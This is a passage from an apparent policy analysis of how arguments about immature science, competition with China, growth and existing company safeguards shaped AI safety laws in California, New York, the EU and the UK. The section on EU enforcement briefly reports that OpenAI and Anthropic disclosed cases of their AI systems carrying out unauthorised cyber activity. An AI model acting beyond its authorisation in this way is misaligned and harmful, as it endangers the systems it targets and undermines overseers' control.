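The size of a fine and the distinction between employee and contractor whistleblowers have nothing to do with how mature the science is. The audits could have been an exception, but Li's group had stressed independent evaluation, so removing them took the bill further from the expert advice. The group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's characteristics, such as its revenue, but the legislature raised the revenue threshold instead of dropping it. On both points, the legislature chose a lighter burden over the experts' recommendation.

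This suggests that scientific caution shaped the general design of SB 53, while cost determined many of its details. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The bill does not prescribe particular tests, so legislators could write it in 2025 without knowing which safety tests were best. It is close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend for that situation.

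SB 53 also kept the parts of SB 1047 that some opponents had accepted. In a 2024 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo supported the whistleblower protections, the plan for a public computing cluster and the new public reporting requirements. All three have counterparts in SB 53. We don't know whether Wiener used the letter as a guide, but it would have been useful to anyone drafting a bill that could avoid a veto.

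Anthropic supported SB 53 and, like the bill's backers, presented it as writing existing company practice into law. It argued that voluntary safeguards may not last, because companies under competitive pressure could cut back their testing and disclosure. A legal duty removes some of that pressure by applying to everyone. The fact that companies already run tests was therefore an argument for self-regulation in 2024 and for binding rules in 2025. The 2025 argument is probably stronger, since a company that already runs tests has little to lose from a duty to continue.

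In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He argued that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on their American rivals, and he compared the situation to the Space Race. He also cited an existing safeguard, OpenAI's agreement to let the federal government test its models.

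The legislature granted a much narrower provision, under which the state's emergency office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of SB 53's incident reporting, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. Signing a voluntary agreement isn't enough. California's main business lobby and two technology trade groups also asked for 60 days to correct violations before a penalty, but didn't get them. In their letter, the groups said little about the science being immature, beyond remarking that researchers may disagree about what counts as a risk.

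The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none, and by September the three business groups were asking for amendments instead of rejecting the bill outright. Lima-Strong (2025) described a tumultuous year of negotiations in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. Newsom presented the law as protecting residents while "pressing the federal government to act on national standards", as quoted in MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025). The Trump administration had made winning the race with China its official aim, so if the competition argument alone could stop a state safety law, it should have stopped this one. But SB 53 imposed so little burden on companies that we can't infer from the result how Newsom would have treated a demanding bill.

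### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it was stricter. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

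Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December to sign the bill if legislators amended it. She had first proposed replacing much of the text with language from SB 53. The compromise removed the ban on risky releases but kept the 72-hour deadline and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, the same reduction as in California, and to $3 million for later violations.

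Hochul said New York was building on California's framework to create a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. This addressed technology companies' constant complaint that a patchwork of state laws is expensive to follow. Companies had lobbied her for a weaker bill, and one of the industry's super PACs had already announced that it would campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. The final text's similarity to SB 53 is consistent with her explanation, but also with industry pressure, since SB 53 was the weaker law. The 72-hour deadline is the clearest sign that the industry did not get everything it wanted.

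Hochul announced the agreement about a week after President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. The order's stated aims included leading the world in AI. Hochul signed the bill despite knowing about the order, the lobbying and the campaign money. As in California, arguments about cost and uniformity reduced what the bill required but did not stop it from becoming law.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

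The fight over a federal ban on state AI laws is the best test of the competition argument because the ban's supporters relied on that argument so heavily. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws specific to AI for ten years. The proposal did not replace the state laws with federal safety rules. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz and officials in the Trump administration, said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. They also made the growth argument, warning that start-ups could not afford to follow so many laws.

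The House vote is poor evidence that this argument persuaded anyone. The ban was a small part of a huge tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known it contained the ban and would have opposed it.

The Senate's budget rules let a simple majority pass the bill, but only if each provision affected the budget. Cruz therefore tied the ban to federal broadband funding, so states that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. State officials who would lose power had already begun to object. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban in May, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, followed in late June. They argued that, whether or not the US was in a race with China, Congress should not stop states from protecting their own residents,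 especially when it had passed no protections itself.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, broke the coalition. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had worked for years on children's safety online. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But a law was exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use those words to challenge the laws she wanted to save.

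Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying that the deal would not protect children, artists and conservatives from technology companies. Her run for governor of Tennessee, which she announced in August, may also have given her a reason to defend state authority. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also opposed the ban, out of a more general distrust of the industry.

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Opposition to the ban was much weaker than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once he knew he would lose. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so an amendment to remove the ban needed four Republicans to reach 51 votes. Blackburn and Hawley already opposed the ban, so only two more were needed.

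The result still counts heavily against the idea that the competition argument decides outcomes. Its supporters included the White House, the Republican leadership in the House, the chairman of the responsible Senate committee and many of the largest technology companies, and the Republican Party broadly accepted their view of China. Dissenting Republicans could oppose them without rejecting that view, because they cared more about protecting children, artists and state authority and didn't believe that beating China required giving up those protections.

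The industry was not fully united either. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt when AI was changing so quickly, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. He argued for leaving room to regulate on technical grounds, because nobody in 2025 could know what rules the models of 2030 would need.

The competition argument probably still helped to get the ban into the House bill and kept most Republicans behind it until the last day. The ban would have preempted every kind of state AI law, from rules on deepfakes to rules on hiring software. A narrower ban covering only frontier models would not have threatened Tennessee's musicians, so it might have kept Blackburn's support.

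### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025. Trump called for a single federal standard and warned that China would otherwise catch up, while the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, sought to add preemption to the annual defence bill. The bill was a promising choice because Congress passes it every year and its focus on national security suited the argument about competition with China. But Republican governors and senators objected again, as did Democrats, and Scalise conceded in early December that preemption would have to go elsewhere.

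Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its immediate effect depended on the courts and on how readily states gave in to the threats. Trump said the goal was American dominance in AI. Large companies had also sought relief from state laws in their own interest, and we can't tell from the order whether Trump's stated goal or the companies' interests mattered more.

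The order also told White House officials to draft a preemption law for Congress, but to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. In March 2026 the White House published its legislative framework, which again asked Congress to override burdensome state laws but added protections for children and creators. Trump's officials were using these exemptions and protections to win over the groups that had defeated them in the Senate, as they had not found a better argument about China.

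The terms offered to opponents kept improving. The ban was ten years in the House's May 2025 proposal, five in a brief agreement between Cruz and Blackburn, and three in the bipartisan House draft of June 2026. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were pairing preemption with federal safety duties well beyond anything in SB 53. The competition argument hardly changed over those 16 months, so it can't explain why the terms improved. Opposition from states, parents' groups and both parties in Congress, along with growing concern about the models themselves, is a better explanation.

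Those talks then stalled. Once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, supporters of preemption will need Democratic agreement to bring a bill to the floor. Congress is therefore less likely to pass a law that only removes state rules than one that replaces them with federal obligations. Until Congress passes a preemption bill, SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law.

### What state roll calls add

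Case histories cover famous bills, which may not be typical. For *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024), Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues instead collected data on which states adopted AI laws and how individual legislators voted on AI bills. They sorted the bills into those that protect consumers and those that promote economic development.

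Democrats and more liberal legislators were more likely to vote for consumer protection. States made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising. Parinandi and colleagues conclude that economic concerns are prominent in AI policymaking and that the usual political divisions may be taking hold.

The economic result is consistent with the growth argument, since legislators worried about jobs may hesitate to burden a growing industry. But if that were the reason, rising unemployment should reduce laws that restrict AI and, if anything, increase laws that promote it. A fall in AI policy as a whole could mean that legislators in a weak economy have more urgent work. The effect of inflation is also hard to separate from that of other events in the same year, because inflation tends to rise and fall across the whole country at once.

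The party result helps explain why the same argument can succeed in one chamber and fail in another, though legislators crossed party lines on the moratorium and in the Senate's 37–0 vote on SB 53. Roll calls don't record legislators' reasons, so a Republican "no" could reflect the immature-science claim, the growth argument or party loyalty. The study was also published before any state had enacted a safety law for frontier models, and legislators may treat a bill about catastrophic risk differently from one about hiring software.

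### The cases compared

In the table, "present" means that someone used the argument to oppose, weaken or override rules. "Absent" means only that the argument does not appear in the letters, drafts and statements discussed above. "Apparently decisive" means that the argument is the best available explanation of the result, though this is not proven.

| Decision | Future solution | Present safeguards | Immature science | Competition | Growth and cost | Other drivers |
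|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 loses its new regulator, August 2024 | Absent | Absent | Apparently decisive | Present | Present | Present: need for votes and Anthropic's support |
| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | Absent | Present | Present | Present in letters, absent from the veto message | Present | Present: lobbying and opposition from House Democrats |
| SB 53 narrowed, then signed, 2025 | Absent | Present, but also used for the bill | Present | Present | Apparently decisive for the narrowing | Present: advice from the governor's experts |
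| RAISE Act weakened, then signed, December 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Apparently decisive: matching California's law |
| Moratorium removed, July 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present, but failed | Present, but failed | Apparently decisive: state authority, children and artists |
| Preemption left out of the defence bill, December 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present, but failed | Present, but failed | Apparently decisive: state authority and divided Republicans |
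| Executive order on state laws, December 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Present: industry requests |
| Preemption talks in Congress, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Present: demands for federal safety duties |

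## The EU AI Act: drafting, code of practice and pressure for delay

American opponents of AI safety rules mostly had to stop bills from becoming law. European opponents had a harder task, because the European Commission had proposed a binding AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and Council were both working towards some version of it. Opponents could realistically hope only to narrow or postpone the law. They tried in 2023, while legislators were adding duties for general-purpose models, and again in 2025, while experts were drafting a code on how to meet those duties. In November 2025 the Commission itself proposed a delay.

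### How general-purpose models came into the law

The Commission's first draft sorted AI by its use. It banned some uses, set requirements for high-risk ones such as hiring, and left most others alone.

In its 2021 response, Google raised an unusual technical objection, according to Yew and Judge. It wanted the EU to prioritize privacy techniques such as federated learning, in which users' devices do part of the training and send back only the results. Google argued that a developer using these techniques could not always show that its data met the requirements in Article 10 of the draft, or give authorities direct access to datasets under Article 64.

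A company can't hand over data it never collected, so the difficulty was real. But the objection was about how to comply with a rule and didn't show that the resulting system was safe. Companies also choose their own training methods, so a broad exemption would have let them avoid the duty by choosing an exempt method. Legislators did not write an explicit exemption for privacy techniques into the law. Google had more success with its request to exempt open-source software.

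After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the debate moved to general-purpose models. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the law, proposed a high-risk classification for AI systems that write complex text without human oversight. By June the Parliament had dropped that idea in favour of separate duties for foundation models, meaning models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

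Lobbying had peaked in between. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to mid-October, including 67 in March, the busiest month. Companies and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of these meetings, up from 56% in 2019–2022. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it worked from public records. The timing fits the idea that lobbyists softened the proposal. It also fits a simpler explanation, that members themselves thought the first version too broad. The conservative member Axel Voss had objected that it would label harmless activities high-risk.

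Senior Commission officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry, or 87%. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the share for 2023 at 78%, possibly because this count covers more of the year. Unlike US lobbying filings, these records link particular officials to the organisations they met, but they still rarely show what anyone argued.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, did describe her meetings to the group. She said OpenAI had assured her it did everything it could to make AI safe but wanted "flexibility", and members of Microsoft's ethics team had pushed for voluntary commitments. Both companies relied on something close to the present-safeguards claim, but the Parliament still adopted binding duties for foundation models.

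### The proposal for a code in place of duties

The strongest challenge came from governments. In autumn 2023, while the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text in private, France turned against the duties for foundation models, and Germany and Italy joined it.

Two start-ups had unusual access to the French and German governments. Mistral AI, a French developer only months old with 22 employees, had Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, as a lobbyist. He had called for more regulation as a minister in 2022, but in 2023 he helped to organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the law would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". He also wrote that its provisions on foundation models would effectively ban European language models. His shares in Mistral have reportedly earned him €23 million. The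 German developer Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover uses of AI and not the models themselves, and the German government took up the same argument.

Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, who dined with President Macron alongside Mistral's representatives. Polu wrote that, for the first time in his life, he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce something based on it the next. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, but Polu didn't say which argument worked, and a founder has reason to exaggerate his access.

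The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the law. Developers would publish technical descriptions of their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that sanctions would come only after systematic breaches and a further impact assessment. A Parliament official told Euractiv the paper was "a declaration of war".

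The paper's main argument was that the risk lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had made the same case in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduced two days earlier. Mensch compared models to the programming language C, which governments allow even though they ban malware written in it.

This is a technical argument, but it doesn't rely on a technical fix, because it places the danger outside the model. One weakness of the comparison with C is that a capable model can give a malicious programmer some of the knowledge he lacks, which C can't do. If hundreds of companies build products on one model, its developer is also in the best position to find and fix a flaw in it. Mensch had a better case against treating every model as dangerous, because many models pose little risk in most uses.

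TechInformed reports that the governments also opposed "un-tested norms", a short form of the claim that the science is immature. The table compares the main reasons with the result.

| Reason | Who gave it | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs would widen Europe's productivity gap with the US | 150 European companies | Growth and competition | Lighter duties for most models |
| The rules would prevent European language models | Cédric O | Competition | Heavier duties only for the largest models |
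| Risk lies in uses, so regulate those | Three governments, Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft | Technical, but not a technical fix | The law regulates models as well |
| The norms are untested | Three governments | Immature science | Binding duties, with a code to fill in details |
| The company already does all it can on safety | OpenAI | Present safeguards | Compulsory evaluation of the largest models |
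| Privacy techniques prevent access to data | Google | Technical, about compliance | No explicit exemption |

Nobody in these records argued that the EU could wait because researchers would solve alignment.

### Who won the compromise

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that gave all developers of general-purpose models some duties on documentation and copyright, with exceptions for open-source models. It placed heavier duties on developers whose models used more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires these developers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, reduce any risks that could affect the EU as a whole, report serious incidents, and protect their models against cyberattack. The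 deal kept the code that the three governments wanted only as a way to help developers comply.

Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for large technology companies, because negotiators had deleted most of the binding obligations the Parliament wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights. Both can be right, since they measure the deal against different proposals. The law included binding duties despite the three governments' opposition, but companies had succeeded in narrowing them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in March 2024, so Mistral escaped the heavier duties at first. Mensch called the final law "perfectly manageable".

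The Council's voting rules may have mattered as much as the arguments. France, Germany and Italy contain almost half of the EU's population, but blocking a law takes at least four countries. Macron kept objecting after the deal, warning on 11 December that Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and risked regulating things it no longer produced (Brussels Signal, 2023). France still joined the other governments in approving the text two months later.

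US opponents used the competition argument to protect a lead over China, while Macron used it to argue that Europe should catch up with both China and the United States, an ally. Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, weakened the case for European independence. Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the company had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The investment was small compared with the €105 million Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding, so it doesn't establish that Microsoft controlled Mistral's position.

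### The code of practice

The AI Act did not fully specify how a developer should assess a dangerous model. The Commission's AI Office therefore appointed independent experts to write a code of practice with input from nearly 1,000 participants. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

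Developers objected to outside testing and to the copyright terms. Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, complained in early 2025 of unworkable and technically unfeasible requirements. Outside testing had already been in dispute in 2023, when Microsoft asked governments to delete references to independent experts from the law and the Biden administration suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

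The experts changed the text in ways that partly met these objections. In the third draft, they moved large-scale discrimination from the risks developers had to assess to those they could consider. In the final code, they kept outside evaluation of the most capable models but allowed exceptions, including one for developers that search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. That exception addresses a practical version of the claim that the science is immature, which is that too few people can do the tests. It should matter less as more people become qualified.

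In spring 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl published a critical report on the process, concluding that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Developers got their own workshops with the experts, while most participants did not. Rights groups opposed the change on discrimination, but some safety researchers also preferred a short list of catastrophic risks, so we can't attribute that change to the companies alone.

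OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the AI Act.

Meta still had to comply with the law after refusing to sign the code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other developers have to find their own way of doing so. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later described such codes as having "limited legal effect". By 2025, therefore, technical objections could change the instructions for meeting a duty, but the duty itself was already law. Most developers apparently found the instructions tolerable, or at least preferable to arguing with the AI Office case by case.

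### The case for delay

European companies had more success with the rules for high-risk uses, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman said there would be none. On 19 November the Commission proposed a pause for the high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

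It gave two kinds of reason. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces the first to a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi warned that excessive regulation could put EU companies at a disadvantage to those in other blocs. His warning combines the growth and competition arguments.

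The other reason was technical. The AI Act states requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into detailed specifications. A company that follows those specifications is legally presumed to comply. The standards were late, and some countries had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. A manufacturer would have had to guess what an inspector would accept, or pay for work that a later standard might make useless.

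The argument for delaying rules because standards are missing is close to the claim that the science is immature, but very different from a promise to solve alignment. Anyone can check whether a standard exists, and the reason for delay disappears once it does. The argument also doesn't imply that AI is safe or soon will be. The delayed rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and have little to do with whether a powerful model might pursue its own goals.

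Companies also have some influence over how quickly standards appear. An anonymous participant in the standards work told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large technology companies led much of it, partly through consultants who don't have to name their clients. An industry can therefore help write the standards and also benefit when they are late, though this account doesn't show that anyone caused the delay on purpose.

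The Commission's estimates suggest that missing standards were only part of the motive. It expected the AI amendments to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Just over half of that, €222.75 million, came from dropping companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, which is unrelated to the missing standards. The delay accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature", so nobody weighed these savings against the harm of leaving people without the protections for longer.

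### What legislators changed

The table compares the proposal with the law that the Parliament and Council adopted in the summer of 2026.

| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | Apply six months after standards or other tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Apply on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Apply 12 months after they are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Apply on 2 August 2028 |
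| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments promote it, with no duty on companies | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Registering systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | Dropped | Kept in a simpler form |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | Six more months | Four more months |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No new ban | New ban |

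The first two rows help test whether late standards explain the delay. If they were the only reason, the high-risk rules should start soon after the standards are ready. The Commission proposed this, with two final deadlines in case the standards never arrived. Legislators instead made those deadlines the fixed start dates, so the rules will stay suspended even if the standards are ready early. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for those same two dates.

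The match doesn't prove that the association persuaded anyone. A fixed date lets a small manufacturer plan, and the Parliament's two responsible committees voted 101 to 9 for their report on the law, which included fixed dates. But legislators dropped the link to standards and accepted the longest delay on offer, which suggests predictability and cost mattered to them as well.

Some supporters of delay also hoped to revisit the AI Act itself. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, cites missing standards and guidance, then proposes using the pause to reconsider whether the Act works and where it needs improvement. A delay justified by a temporary technical problem can create an opportunity for permanent changes on other grounds.

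The duty on staff knowledge, which had applied since February 2025, is now weaker, although the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that nothing already in force was rolled back. The guide is right about the duties for general-purpose models. Elsewhere the law became stricter, with a new ban on systems intended to make the prohibited images and on systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. Legislators thus made a developer's safeguards a condition for selling the product, which reverses the way the present-safeguards claim is usually used.

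### Lobbying money and American pressure

Organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their yearly spending in a public transparency register. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the digital industry's total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, and Cierra, a company blog, puts it at €151 million in 2025. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined total of more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. As with the US totals, nobody can tell how much of this was spent on AI.

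In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* compared the Commission's wider digital package with the positions of large technology companies and found many similarities. These similarities are consistent with corporate influence, but other groups wanted some of the same changes. An association of small businesses asked legislators to tie the high-risk rules to the standards, and the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civic groups supported this. Consumer and civil rights groups opposed much of the package, and legislators restored part of what these groups had asked to keep, including registration.

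The watchdogs also accuse the Trump administration of helping the companies. The AI Now Institute describes how US officials used meetings in Davos, Paris and Munich in early 2025 to present foreign regulation as an economic attack on American firms. In the same period, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. But American pressure began before Trump returned to office. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes a late push by the US government to weaken the AI Act. Such pressure can also backfire, because European politicians, the AI Now Institute notes, did not want to appear to give in to Washington, and digital rules gave them something to bargain with in trade disputes.

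### Enforcement since August 2026

The omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand evaluations of a model, restrict access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Officials can interview company staff and have opened a channel for whistleblowers.

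JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about cases in which their AI systems had carried out unauthorised cyber activity. Officials may ask for technical records and order changes to systems that do not meet the law's requirements, so their response to these cases will be the first serious test of how much the new powers matter in practice.

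### The same arguments with a different result

European opponents used almost every argument that American opponents did, and had support from heads of government, but the EU still passed binding duties for frontier models and kept them. Competition and growth arguments alone are therefore not enough to stop such a law. They did affect which companies the EU law covers and when some of its rules take effect.

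One likely reason is that the law had already been proposed before the arguments intensified. Opponents of a bill in the US win if Congress does nothing, but in Brussels in late 2023, inaction would have meant abandoning two and a half years of work shortly before a European election, which few governments wanted.

Where the affected companies are based also matters. Most developers above the EU's computing threshold are American, so the heavier duties put little burden on European companies. Legislators instead postponed the high-risk rules, which would have applied to thousands of European manufacturers, employers and software firms. This is consistent with the growth argument working best when the affected companies are local, as they were for California's legislators.

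The technical reason would also explain the same pattern, because developers of general-purpose models had a finished code of practice while companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. If the standards are ready well before the next deadline in December 2027 and governments still ask for another postponement, the cost to European companies will be the better explanation.

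## The UK's promised AI bill and the reasons given for waiting

The EU passed an AI law and then postponed parts of it. The UK government promised a law on the most powerful models in 2024 and had still not introduced one in December 2026. Ministers could delay it without a vote, so there is no voting record to study. The best evidence of their reasons is what they said in Parliament when asked about it, mostly in the House of Lords.

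### From a white paper to a promise

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles to AI and proposed no new law. It relied on the growth argument, warning that rigid requirements could hold back innovation. Lord Harper, who served in that government, still defended the principles in a 2026 debate, according to the official record republished by Westminster Brief. But by then he also wanted a short law requiring regulators to apply them.

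Sunak, then prime minister, gave a second reason for waiting in October 2023, the immature-science claim. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand, and said the government would build its own capacity to test models. Days later he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where representatives of 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety. His government also launched the AI Safety Institute to test models before and after release, as a Conservative peer recalled in a January 2026 debate, also on Westminster Brief.

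In its February 2024 reply to feedback on the white paper, the government said that every country would eventually need to legislate, once the risks were better understood. By this reasoning, the institute's research would prepare the way for a law, but ministers set no date or test for when they would know enough.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on … companies developing the most powerful AI models", as a peer later quoted it to ministers (Westminster Brief). After winning the election, the government repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which lists its plans for new laws, but named no bill. That November, when the AI Safety Institute was central to the case for a law, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

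### The delays of 2025

In February 2025 the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Taken at face value, this means the government found the declaration too weak. But the refusal also put the UK on Washington's side a few weeks after President Trump took office, and the government may also have wanted to please him.

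Three days later Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than on bias or freedom of speech. One peer later complained that the government had "inexplicably renamed" it and muddled two distinct concepts. The new name suited an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety, but the institute kept testing for the dangers the promised bill was meant to address. The change is therefore better evidence of how ministers wanted to present the work than of whether they thought it could replace a law.

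Later that month, the press reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid putting off AI companies. Ministers seldom gave this reason in public, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the other reasons, though a government would have good cause to keep it quiet.

Copyright added another delay. Musicians, writers and publishers were fighting a proposal to let developers train AI on their work unless they opted out, and by mid-2025 Kyle was planning a broader bill that would cover copyright as well as safety. In July 2026 a minister admitted that the government's earlier copyright proposals had not won the support of either the creative or the technology industry (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The dispute explains why a broad bill would be slow, but not why a narrow one had to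 wait, because Parliament could require a handful of developers to allow safety tests without settling the copyright question.

The 2026 King's Speech contained no AI bill, but it did include a "regulating for growth" bill. This would let businesses test new products in sandboxes, which are supervised trials where some of the usual rules don't apply. One peer warned that a successful trial could lead ministers to disapply a law permanently. So the government found parliamentary time for a bill related to AI, but one that would make rules more flexible.

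### What peers asked and what ministers answered

Peers raised advanced AI repeatedly in the first seven months of 2026. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government on 26 and 29 January (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026; Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026), and Lord Leong did so on 3 February (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The table pairs the main challenges with the replies.

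| Challenge from a peer | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Ministers promised binding rules and have not even held a consultation (26 January) | Existing regulators are already acting, and ministers will update the House if they plan a consultation |
| Regulating the uses of AI gives developers "a free pass" (January) | Ministers must be careful about which level to regulate and find out what is best first |
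| No technical solution for controlling superintelligence is in sight (January) | The institute is distributing up to £15 million for alignment research |
| The UK should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence (29 January) | Testing in collaboration with companies is "the best way to proceed" |
| The UK should require reports on catastrophic risk before release, as California does (3 February) | The government is investing in British AI firms and skills |
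| Why did the government drop its original commitment? (after the King's Speech) | AI has many uses, and each regulator understands its own sector |
| The institute can't compel companies to do anything (16 July) | "We will legislate where we need to" |

Ministers relied most on the argument that regulators should control AI "at the point of use". France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument against the EU's duties for foundation models. It is a reasonable argument against having one regulator for hospitals, banks and schools, but a weak one against acting on the 2024 promise, which concerned the companies that build the most powerful models. Ministers usually said that *most* AI should be regulated this way, which is compatible with a law covering the few most capable models.

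The growth argument usually appeared too. Lord Leong said any legislation must avoid "stifling innovation" and keep the UK competitive (Westminster Brief). Lady Alexander, a Labour peer, said, "The US fears falling behind China; the UK fears impeding growth". Some peers opposed regulation more firmly than ministers did. One said that Anthropic had given its Mythos model to the institute for a safety evaluation, and that this showed companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. This is a clear claim about present safeguards, but he also made a competition argument, warning that rules would make the UK lose its place as third in the AI race.

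Anthropic's decision shows only that one company cooperated over one model, which is less than he concluded from it. Another peer used the same case to argue for a law, because a less careful company might have released a dangerous model.

### Whether the institute became a reason not to legislate

The UK is the best place to look for a technical-fix argument because its government built one of the world's leading institutes for testing AI. Ministers mentioned the institute in almost every reply, but they did not say that its researchers would solve alignment and so make a law unnecessary.

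In the January debate, a peer cited ControlAI's claim that nobody had a technical solution in sight and asked for the government's view. The minister described the £15 million fund but offered no optimistic forecast, saying that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. He treated alignment research as one part of the government's work, alongside testing and international cooperation.

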